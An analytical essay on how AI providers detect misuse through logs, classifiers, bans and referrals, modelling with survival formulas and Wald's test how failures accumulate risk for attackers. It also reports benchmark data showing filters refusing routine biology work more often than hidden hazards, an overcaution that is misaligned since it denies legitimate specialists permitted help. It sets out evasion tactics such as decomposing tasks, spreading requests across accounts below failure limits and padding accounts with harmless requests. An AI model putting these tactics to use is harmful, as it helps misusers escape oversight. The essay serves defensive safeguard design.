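# How detection risk builds up when failed attempts to misuse AI leave traces

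## What happens when a misuse attempt fails

OpenAI and Anthropic run the AI models behind ChatGPT and Claude on servers they control. Customers use the models through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. Either way, the request and the answer pass through the provider's systems, so the provider can record both. Some customers ask for help with weapons, malware or fraud. The safeguards providers have built against this are imperfect, and a person whose request fails can often try again.

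An *attempt* is one request, or one try at a step, made in pursuit of a harmful goal. A *campaign* is all the attempts one actor makes towards one goal, across every session and account. Even a failed attempt may leave the provider a *trace*, such as a log entry, a classifier's score, payment details or a network address. This applies only to models that a provider hosts. Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on a private machine, where the developer can't see how it is used.

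### From refusal to referral

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of what can follow a harmful request. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level. This one covers a hypothetical developer, whose safeguards the researchers chose to resemble what they expect leading companies to use. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

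When someone sends this developer's assistant a harmful request, an input classifier, a separate model that scores text for signs of misuse, checks it first. If the classifier classifies the request as harmful, it blocks the request and logs the incident. Otherwise the request goes to the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse. If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier checks the question and answer together and can still block the answer and log the incident. Only the classifiers log incidents in this design, so a refusal by the assistant does not necessarily count against the account.

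A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension. If the requests continue, the developer warns the user and then closes the account (a *ban*). When the recorded incidents are serious enough, a person reviews them and makes a *referral*, a report to the police or another authority on the developer's own initiative. The developer also verifies each customer's identity before giving access, which is called a *know-your-customer* (KYC) check, so a banned user will struggle to open a new account and may arouse suspicion by trying.

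Real companies follow roughly this path, though human reviewers can come in earlier. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes automated systems that raise a *flag*, an internal mark that an account or conversation looks like misuse. Trained staff then read the conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review, or find an offence that warrants a ban. The company investigates a smaller set of cases more deeply, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

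According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked answer, and bans accounts for egregious behaviour "in a very limited set of circumstances". Repeated violations make a harsher response more likely. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists past or repeat violations among the factors in its enforcement decisions, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations as one ground for a ban. Users can appeal these decisions, and OpenAI has separate appeal routes for warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures.

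In November 2026, OpenAI introduced measures against requests for child sexual abuse material on ChatGPT. ChatGPT ends the conversation, displays a warning and, for signed-in users, hides the chat from the history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI may also suspend the account, and repeat violations can lead to a longer suspension or, after a separate review, closure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the first suspension lasts 24 hours, but Business Today found no standard 24-hour period in OpenAI's help pages. The measures apply to personal accounts on the web and mobile apps, but not to business workspaces, voice mode or the desktop apps. Two weeks before introducing these measures, OpenAI announced similar ones for violence. ChatGPT will be able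 to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

Published counts of bans and referrals don't show how many failed attempts typically come before either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, but that total also covers breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. Some of the bans were mistakes, since Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same months and overturned 42,000 bans. Reported referrals are far fewer. OpenAI made more than 200 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which notes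 that the company disclosed neither a figure for an earlier quarter nor the number of users involved. The two counts come from different companies and measure different things, so they can't be used to calculate how often a ban leads to a referral.

### One request, one account, many accounts

When a misuse attempt fails, the provider's options depend on whether it can see only that request, the account's activity over time, or activity across many accounts.

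A monitor that judges each request alone is *stateless*. Its main advantage is that it can block an answer before the user reads it. It also works on users with no history, including those who have just opened an account. But because it checks only the current request, it can't distinguish a student's chemistry question from the same question asked by a poisoner, or the first try at a forbidden request from the fiftieth. An actor can exploit this through *decomposition*, splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) while limiting both computing costs and interference with innocent users. A monitor that checks every request therefore has to be cheap to run and can't block requests on slight suspicion.

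Monitoring an account over time reveals some of the misuse that is not visible in a single request. A *stateful* monitor judges each request together with earlier ones, so it can detect a run of refusals, or a series of innocuous questions that add up to something worse. OpenAI says of its own service that one message may seem harmless while the pattern within a long conversation, or across several, does not. Its later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes updates meant to catch risk that emerges gradually. Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a system summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level. It applies this to computer use, where Claude operates a machine on the user's behalf, and to possible cyberattacks. The company gives automated influence operations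 as an example of behaviour that may look like a violation only in aggregate.

Accounts don't reliably identify individual people, because a company that builds a product on Claude may send all its customers' requests through one API account. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* describes passing along an identifier for each end user as optional for such businesses. These identifiers let Anthropic trace violations more precisely. Without them, one person's repeated misuse may go unnoticed among other customers' requests. Providers also delete data on various schedules, and under a *zero data retention* (ZDR) agreement the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, which leaves little for later comparison.

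Enforcement rules create another weakness at this level. Anthropic's older statement, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes metrics on users who break the rules, with automated actions and reviews that begin at set thresholds. Money launderers evade banks' reporting thresholds by *structuring*, or splitting a large transaction into several that each fall below the limit. A patient misuser could similarly spread AI requests across accounts so that none reaches the threshold for a flag.

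To detect someone who does this, the provider has to look at many accounts together and tell which accounts or sessions belong to the same actor, an ability called *linkage*. Shared payment details, shared network addresses, or the same unusual request in several places might reveal the connection. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as sudden spikes in activity, against typical account usage, checks its own records against outside threat data, and watches forums where criminals gather. This is the only one of the three spans in which a provider can recognize a campaign spread over a dozen accounts. It is also the least certain, because strangers who share an office network can look like one person, and a careful actor can make their accounts look unrelated. Providers often investigate after the event, when the actor may already have received some answers. Even with good linkage, a provider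 cannot see from its own logs what the actor asked a competitor's model.

### Two calculations

Imagine a harmful project with *n* steps, each of which requires the AI's help. At every step an attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past the safeguards, independently of what happened before. If the actor gets only one try per step, the chance of passing all of them is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *pⁿ*.

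With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, this comes to 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Safeguards that fail a fifth of the time look very strong on this calculation because the actor must get past them ten times in a row.

Now let the actor retry. The chance of passing a step at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of passing all *n* steps is

[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]ⁿ.

For the same ten steps, ten tries at each give the actor a 32 per cent chance of finishing. Twenty tries give 89 per cent and thirty give almost 99. As *k* grows, the chance approaches 1 for any *n* and any *p* above zero. The actor doesn't need much persistence, since each step takes 1/*p* = 5 attempts on average and the whole project takes about fifty, of which forty fail.

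Both calculations rest on strong assumptions. Attempts are rarely independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse the next version for the same reason. Some steps in any serious project don't involve AI. The actor must also recognise a good answer, which a beginner in a technical field may not be able to do. Even so, the calculations show the two extremes of the problem. They assume identical safeguards, and the only difference is that one failure ends the campaign in the first, while failures have no consequences for the actor in the second.

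Real services lie between these extremes. Attackers can retry, but each failed attempt has some chance *h*, called the *stopping risk*, of ending the campaign. How large must *h* be for most campaigns to end within forty failures, and can providers make it that large in practice?

Clymer and colleagues instead treat failure as a delay, and measure safeguards by how long it takes to get around them. In the main test they propose, the developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards. When the red team does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time, but lets them continue. A separate team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. The developer then compares the total delay with estimates of how long a novice, defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000,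 would be willing to persist. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also describes this work in terms of how much safeguards slow bad actors down.

On this view, a ban delays the actor by some number of days, and a campaign ends when the actor runs out of patience. That seems right for account bans when the actor can get a replacement account. It fits arrests poorly, because an actor in custody can't continue just by being patient. The effect of a failed attempt therefore depends largely on what its traces lead to, such as a ban or an arrest.

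### Removing the actor, warning the actor, repairing the safeguard

A trace can work against misuse in three ways, and they need different things from the provider.

The most direct response is to remove the actor. A ban does this only if it reaches the person behind the account, so OpenAI says it may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. A referral to law enforcement can go further. Rijo recounts the case of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the authorities held the farmer for 54 days. The farmer's lawyer denies his client's guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation.

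A trace can also deter the actor, who remains free to carry on but decides against it out of fear or second thoughts. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents the November measures partly in these terms, as interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. The Indian Express reports that two child-protection organisations, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, helped to frame the warnings. Deterrence requires the user to know or suspect that someone has noticed, so a silent flag doesn't deter anyone on its own. The effect is also hard to measure, because when a warned user stops making attempts, the provider can't easily tell whether that person gave up or went to another service.

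Finally, the provider can use the trace to repair the safeguard. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues collects jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse, and adds them to the training data for both the assistant and its classifiers, which are updated every 24 hours. Some of these jailbreaks come from the output classifier, which catches attempts that have already got past the assistant. Such an attempt gives the actor no answer and exposes a method that nearly worked. Anthropic describes a similar process for Claude, in which flagged outputs can lead to changes in training or in the standing instructions that the model receives.

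Repair requires no linkage and no knowledge of who the actor is. It doesn't stop the campaign, but it lowers *p* for that actor and for everyone else who relies on the same method. If repairs halve *p* from 0.2 to 0.1 in the ten-step example, the average campaign needs a hundred attempts instead of fifty, and failures rise from forty to ninety. If each failure also carries a risk of being stopped, the actor faces that risk more than twice as often.

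## The chance of finishing a campaign before being stopped

In the ten-step example, an actor who can retry without consequences fails about forty times before finishing. But if each failure has a 1.8 per cent chance of ending the campaign, only half of campaigns finish, and at 5 per cent only about one in six does. These figures assume that a ban is final and that the actor must find a separate way past the safeguards at every step, which isn't true of many real campaigns.

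### The survival formula

Take a single step. With chance *p*, the actor's request gets past the safeguards and the actor moves on. With chance (1 − *p*)*h*, the request fails and the failure ends the campaign. With chance (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*), the request fails without consequences and the actor can try again from the same position. If *s* is the chance of eventually passing the step, then

*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)*s*,

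and solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*].

The actor has to pass *n* steps, so the chance of finishing the campaign is *sⁿ*.

When *h* is 1, *s* equals *p*, which gives the one-in-ten-million chance of an actor who gets a single try per step. When *h* is 0, *s* equals 1, so an actor who can retry forever always finishes. With *p* = 0.2 and *n* = 10, the chance of finishing is 68 per cent at *h* = 0.01, 16 per cent at *h* = 0.05 and 0.3 per cent at *h* = 0.2. These numbers, and those calculated from them below, are illustrations and not estimates, because *p* is a convenient choice and *h* can't be worked out from the ban counts that providers publish.

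It is easier to see what drives the result by counting failures. A step produces (1 − *p*)/*p* failures on average, so a campaign that nobody interrupts produces *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*. When *h* is small,

*sⁿ* ≈ exp(−*n*(1 − *p*)*h*/*p*).

The exponent is the expected number of failures multiplied by the stopping risk *h*. An attacker who keeps retrying usually finishes when this product is far below 1, but the accumulated risk favours the defender when it is about 1 or more. With forty expected failures, the product reaches 1 at *h* = 0.025, where the exact chance of finishing is 39 per cent.

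The approximation understates the actor's chances when *h* is large. At *h* = 0.2 it gives 0.03 per cent, about an eighth of the true figure. This is because forty failures is only an average. Some lucky actors finish with far fewer, and when *h* is large they make up most of those who finish.

The number of steps matters as much as the stopping risk. At *h* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.2, a project that needs one forbidden answer succeeds 83 per cent of the time, while one that needs twenty succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time. Weak safeguards make bans less effective because fewer attempts fail. If 80 per cent of attempts get through, a ten-step campaign produces only two or three failures, and at the same *h* the actor finishes 88 per cent of the time. If a provider's repairs cut *p* from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of finishing ten steps falls from 16 per cent to 2.4 per cent, even though the stopping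 risk per failure hasn't changed. Blocking requests and banning users therefore work better together than either does alone.

### When banned users come back

Suppose a banned actor keeps the answers already received and can open another account to resume at the step where the ban came. At each step, the actor either passes (with chance *s*) or loses an account (with chance 1 − *s*) and tries the step again. An actor who can replace *m* banned accounts finishes a campaign of *n* steps if they pass the *n*th step before ban number *m* + 1.

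To find the chance of finishing after exactly *k* bans, note that the last event must be a passed step. The *k* bans can fall anywhere among the *n* + *k* − 1 events before it, and there are C(*n* + *k* − 1, *k*) ways to arrange them, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding up the possibilities gives

chance of finishing = Σ C(*n* + *k* − 1, *k*) *sⁿ* (1 − *s*)ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to *m*.

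For ten steps and *p* = 0.2, this gives:

| Stopping risk per failure | One account | Three accounts | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 5% | 18% |

At *h* = 0.05, an actor with a few spare accounts can undo most of the defender's advantage. Forty failures at that risk lead to two bans on average, so three accounts are enough for a typical campaign. At *h* = 0.2, the average campaign would lose eight accounts, so an actor with five is likely to run out.

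Much of this is because the actor keeps the answers they got before each ban. If each ban forced the actor to start again from the first step, three accounts at *h* = 0.05 would give a 41 per cent chance of finishing instead of 68 per cent. But a provider usually can't take back an answer that someone has read, so the higher figure is more realistic for projects that consist mainly of gathering information.

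Suppose instead that accounts are unlimited, but each ban has a 50 per cent chance of exposing the whole campaign because investigators link the accounts and find the person behind them. Each failure then has a 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 chance of ending the campaign, and the original formula gives a 39 per cent chance of finishing. If only a tenth of bans expose the campaign, the chance of finishing rises to 82 per cent. Closing accounts faster does little for a provider whose bans rarely expose the campaign, and some formal results limit what a provider can achieve when nothing links the accounts.

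### Uneven risks and shared methods

The formula uses the same *h* for every failure, but in practice the risk often grows with the number of failures, since OpenAI and Anthropic both treat repeated violations more severely. If a provider ignores the first nine failures on an account and bans the user at the tenth, an actor with one account finishes the ten-step project 0.2 per cent of the time. A constant *h* of 0.1 also allows ten failures on average, but 3.5 per cent of actors finish, because some are lucky enough to survive a longer run of failures than the fixed limit allows.

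A failure limit is also easier to evade, because an actor who knows it can abandon each account after nine failures. Five accounts then allow 45 failures, which is enough to finish the campaign 68 per cent of the time without a ban. This is the AI equivalent of structuring, and it works only if the provider counts failures separately for each account.

The risk also differs between actors, and an average hides this. Suppose half of all actors know how to avoid notice entirely, while the other half face a stopping risk of 0.1. The average risk is 0.05, which in the formula gives a 16 per cent chance of finishing. But 52 per cent of actors finish, because all the careful ones do and so do a few of the others. A provider that estimates stopping risk from bans across all its users could therefore badly overestimate the risk for the most skilled ones.

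Assuming that the steps are independent is an even bigger problem, because one method of getting past the safeguards may work for all ten requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes universal jailbreaks as recipes that let a user carry out harmful processes involving many interactions with a model. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives extra weight to methods that work on many tasks, partly because they are more likely to cover every step of an attack.

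With a universal jailbreak, most failures come during the search for the method, and the remaining steps go quickly. This helps the actor even if the expected number of failures stays the same, because the actor needs early luck in only one search rather than in each of ten separate steps. If all forty expected failures belong to one search, the chance of finding the method before being stopped is 1/(1 + 40*h*). At *h* = 0.05 that is 33 per cent, twice the figure for ten separate steps, and at *h* = 0.2 it is 11 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

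The search may take far more than forty failures, however. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's classifiers through a bounty programme in which the company invited people to break them. Participants looked for methods of getting the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, an automated score found at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. On the newest system, participants found one such method in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. They found no method that got answers to all eight questions at that level.

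That single discovery took 30 hours. At the average pace of all participants, about 114 attempts an hour, it would have involved roughly 3,400 attempts. If each failure carried a one in a thousand risk of being stopped, someone would have about a 3 per cent chance of getting through that many failures. A risk too small to matter in the ten-step example could therefore end most searches for a universal method.

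This calculation probably overstates the defender's chances. Participants in a bounty programme have little reason to limit their attempts, while an actor who fears a ban would try less often and more carefully. Many requests in a search may also look harmless and so carry no risk of detection. The success rate is uncertain too, because it is based on one discovery. On three earlier systems, Cunningham and colleagues report 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000. The newest system has the lowest rate, but one more discovery would change its place in the ranking. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with 5 vulnerabilities, using automated tools and substantial effort.

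Specialists can also search much faster than these averages suggest. Davies reports that his team broke the safeguards of one model in about ten minutes, using a public method it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Within a single model, he reports about five hours for a narrow group of biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful categories. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a fortyfold improvement in safeguards against biological misuse between two models, but the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

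More recent results are similarly mixed. According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AISI needed hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, compares models by the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost differs more than a hundredfold across four leading models, and that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit on the cost, and is less than half the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical novice.

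These search times don't measure how many attempts would have led to a ban, so they can't replace *h*, but they do show why the average number of failures varies so much between actors. An actor who copies a working method skips the search. If the method gets 90 per cent of requests through, the actor finishes ten steps 95 per cent of the time even at *h* = 0.05. Practising on a model that nobody monitors has a similar effect, because the provider doesn't see those failures and can't act on them.

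### Catching successful requests

So far only failures have carried a risk, but a monitor can also flag a request after the actor has received the answer. If each successful answer carries a 5 per cent risk that the provider ends the campaign, the first nine answers in the ten-step example must all escape notice before the tenth completes the project. That lowers the chance of finishing at *h* = 0.05 from 16 per cent to 10 per cent. Even an actor with a perfect jailbreak, who never fails, would finish only 63 per cent of the time.

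An early proposal for managing misuse depends on this effect. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues that a company could prevent catastrophic misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models. The proposal combines bans with identity checks, which would also help the authorities find and prosecute offenders. The post appeared on the AI Alignment Forum and on the website of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that later worked with AISI on the safety case.

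Customers would have to submit identification, such as a passport, to use a model with advanced biological knowledge. Several automated monitors would examine the requests and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would permanently ban anyone found seeking help with biological weapons and report them to the FBI. It would also permanently ban users if it found evidence that they had tried to jailbreak the model, so a malicious user could be caught while still looking for a working jailbreak, before asking for anything dangerous.

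In an example from Redwood Research's post, a weapons project needs 100 requests and the monitors have a 5 per cent chance of catching each one. The chance of catching the actor before the project is complete is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent. The monitors also mistakenly flag 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests, which matters when most users are innocent. The reasoning works best for long projects. The same monitors would catch an actor who needed 30 requests 79 per cent of the time, and one who needed ten requests only 40 per cent of the time. According to the post, a few exceptionally good answers might be enough for some dangerous projects, but are unlikely to help much with biological weapons.

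The example also treats the 5 per cent chance as independent from one request to the next, which is a strong assumption because an actor who gets around the monitors once may be able to use the same method again. If half of all actors could always avoid the monitors and the other half faced a 10 per cent chance per request, the average would still be 5 per cent, but half of the campaigns would succeed. The post acknowledges that the plan fails if someone can consistently get past both the model's safeguards and its monitors. It proposes using several different monitors, in the hope that no single method defeats them all, and having red teams test whether this works. The company should be very likely to catch a red team that sends about 50 varied harmful requests.

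Even with a detection rate of 99.4 per cent, about one of 200 independent campaigns would be expected to succeed. The post proposes that the company withdraw the model or strengthen its monitoring if its reports have led to more than three open FBI investigations into attempted weapons projects. This would help if detected campaigns usually come before a successful one, but it can't undo an early success.

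For cybercrime, the post proposes a looser standard. Criminals already employ many skilled hackers, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper. A company might keep the damage below $100 million by preventing more than 100,000 harmful requests in total, without stopping every campaign. But identity checks may not be practical on a general-purpose service, and bans are much less likely to last without them.

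### Counting a ban as lost time

Clymer and colleagues treat failure as a delay and ask whether a novice trying to produce a dangerous pathogen would still have enough time to succeed. Their "attempt" is the whole project, so it corresponds to a campaign rather than a single request.

In the main test, a paid red team works through a collection of harmful requests. Its members submit the useful parts of the assistant's answers for scoring, and move on to another request when the score is high enough. They may start with the easiest requests, while a real novice would have to ask for help in the order the project required. During the test, the developer makes repairs every day, or sooner if a red teamer has obtained three answers. Without the extra repairs, a red teamer who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the entire collection in a day. The hypothetical experts expect a real novice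 to benefit from at most three answers a day, so the novice would still be working on the project when the next repair came.

This test represents bans as the time penalties described earlier, which a separate team estimates. AI Security Institute researchers say the work is split because testing all the safeguards together is difficult in practice. A red team testing bans can't use illegal methods that a criminal might use to get an account, so the safety case relies on expert judgement to correct for this.

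Adding the penalties to the time spent on jailbreaking gives a curve, *E*(*r*), for the total time needed to get around the safeguards for *r* requests. It is a random variable, since some people find a method sooner than others. Clymer and colleagues then compare *P*ₚᵣₑ(*t*), the novice's chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected assistant, with *P*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*), the chance with safeguards in place. If the novice makes *Q* requests per day, their fourth equation connects the two:

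*P*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *P*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*).

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day. Without safeguards, the ninetieth request comes after 30 days. If getting around the safeguards for all ninety takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 90 days. The safeguards delay the answers without making them less useful. To calculate the yearly risk, the developer averages the chance of success over the lengths of time novices are willing to spend, then multiplies by the number of projects per year and the expected damage from a success.

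The final result, uplift, is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no AI assistant. The paper's second equation appears to contain a misprint, because it uses *P*ₚᵣₑ to calculate the risk with no assistant. By the paper's definitions, it should use *P*ₙₒₙₑ, the chance of success without AI. As printed, the calculation could never produce a positive uplift. Even if the safeguards did nothing, *P*ₚₒₛₜ would equal *P*ₚᵣₑ, and the assistant would appear to add no risk.

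Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they argue that a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them:

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
2. The number of projects per year is fixed, and they start at an even rate.
3. The projects are independent of each other.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time a project takes.
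5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
6. They need a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more.

The two-week minimum limits the argument to slow projects, and the paper acknowledges that the case is hard to make when a small number of requests could cause serious harm. Independence fails if one person publishes a jailbreak that others can use instead of finding their own. The fourth assumption leaves out arrest, and the fifth leaves out people who respond to the threat of a ban by asking for less help.

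The researchers simulate a shared jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards stop working partway through the year, when some novices are already midway through their projects. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, which leaves time to repair the safeguards or restrict access within the developer's one-month deadline. The researchers assume that the new jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to start projects. That seems optimistic for a method that becomes widely known, and they describe their model's parameters as highly uncertain.

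Treating a ban as a delay gives similar results to the replaceable-account calculation, because the actor's spare time determines how many bans they can absorb. In the ten-step example at *h* = 0.05, an actor with 30 days to spare beyond the work itself can absorb four bans if a new account takes a week to get, and finishes 93 per cent of the time. The figure is 68 per cent at two weeks per account and 43 per cent at 30 days. If replacement takes longer than the actor's spare time, the first ban ends the campaign and the chance of finishing drops to 16 per cent. A stricter identity check can therefore make the first ban final, even if the provider catches people no more often.

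A developer could include arrests in the time model by giving *E*(*r*) some chance of being infinite, which would bring back the stopping risk from the survival formula. That chance would depend on how often flagged requests lead to referrals and how often referrals lead to the right person, neither of which the test of identity checks measures.

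## What repeated flags prove about a user

The survival formula covers only attackers. A provider also checks requests from far more people who mean no harm, and its monitors flag some of those requests by mistake. Before banning someone or calling the police, the provider has to judge how likely a flagged account is to belong to an attacker. Repeated flags can turn a weak suspicion into near certainty, but only if the monitors' mistakes are random, which they aren't for people whose legitimate work looks like misuse.

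### From one flag to three

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million users are attackers. The provider's monitor flags half of the attackers' requests and one in 1,000 of everyone else's, which is the false alarm rate in Redwood Research's example. If each user sends one request, the monitor flags 50 attackers and about 10,000 other people, so a user with one flag has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being an attacker.

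After everyone sends a second request, about 25 attackers and ten innocent users have two flags, so the chance that a user with two flags is an attacker rises to 71 per cent. After a third request, about 12 attackers and an expected 0.01 innocent users have three flags, so the chance rises to 99.9 per cent.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same figures more directly. The odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 99,999. Each flag multiplies them by 500, because attackers' requests trigger flags 500 times as often as other people's (0.5/0.001). After *k* flags in a row,

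odds = 500ᵏ / 99,999.

Each unflagged request roughly halves the odds, so nine of them cancel one flag, and a user with three flags in twelve requests is back at 71 per cent. But an attacker could pad an account with harmless requests, so a provider may not want to count unflagged requests in a user's favour.

Ignoring the rate of false flags is unfair to heavy users. If each innocent request has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged, someone who sends 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and an 8 per cent chance of three or more. Someone who sends 10,000 will collect ten flags on average. A rule that bans users at their third flag, however long that takes, would eventually ban almost everyone who uses the service enough.

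Some kinds of flag are strong enough to act on alone. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with those of known illegal images. An innocent image is very unlikely to match. Flags from a classifier that scores questions about chemistry or computer security are far less certain.

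### Setting a threshold

The same problem arises in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it flags one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions lowers that share much less. A detector that catches 70 per cent of them at the lower false alarm rate still has 58 per cent real alarms.

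Axelsson expected staff to ignore a detector if half of its alarms were false. He found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who operate power stations, factories and ships. He found that several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed, although the best came close to meeting it.

His calculation judges each event separately. Counting flags per user reduces false alarms, because a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 becomes one in a million for two independent flags in a row. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a similar approach. It argues that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but that ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting.

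How long should the provider wait? The statistician Abraham Wald developed a formal answer in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. In the example, each user starts with a score of 1. The provider multiplies the score by 500 for each flag and by about 0.5 for each unflagged request, and makes a decision once the score crosses an upper or lower limit. If α is the acceptable chance of banning an innocent user and β the acceptable chance of clearing an attacker, the limits are approximately

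upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α).

With α at one in a million and β at 10 per cent, the limits are 900,000 and 0.1. Two flags in a row give a score of 250,000, which isn't enough for a ban, but a third takes it to 125 million. Four unflagged requests in a row clear the user. Among the 10 million users, this test would ban at least 90 of the 100 attackers and at most about ten innocent people. Setting α at one in 1,000 could allow roughly 10,000 mistaken bans. No test with the same error rates needs fewer requests on average, as long as the requests are independent.

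Clearing someone after four requests makes little sense on an AI service, where the fifth could be harmful. The provider can restart the test instead, but α then applies to each round, and a heavy user goes through many rounds. The provider also has to know how often its monitor flags attackers, which is hard to measure when it doesn't see the attackers the monitor misses.

### People whose work looks like an attack

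Wald's test, as used here, also assumes that there are only two kinds of user. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a legitimate specialist, such as a virologist or a security tester, and the monitor flags specialists as often as attackers. The 10 million users then include 1,000 specialists. After two requests, about 250 specialists, 25 attackers and ten ordinary users have two flags. A user with two flags therefore has a 9 per cent chance of being an attacker, compared with 71 per cent if there were no specialists.

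Flags after the second hardly change the chance that a user is an attacker. They rule out ordinary users but don't distinguish attackers from specialists. There are ten specialists for every attacker, so the chance never rises above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Wald's test would ban at least 900 specialists along with the 90 attackers.

Specialists may fare even worse with real filters than this. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software it works through. The tests used 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard, usually in an attached data file. Nearly every system refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 per cent for the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 per cent for the hazardous ones.

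Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had examined the data. Systems that refused more of one set of tasks also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to filters reacting to the wording of a request. One routine task, for example, was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. For a similar reason, *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biology prompts, examines both how often each model refuses and how well it distinguishes between levels of risk.

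If a monitor flags specialists more often than attackers, each additional flag makes it less likely that the user is an attacker. If it flagged specialists at a rate of 60 per cent and attackers at 50 per cent, ten flags in a row would leave a 1.6 per cent chance that the user is an attacker. The benchmark doesn't show that this happens on real services. Its hazardous tasks were designed to be hard to spot, its routine tasks contained many alarming terms, and a refusal doesn't necessarily count against an account.

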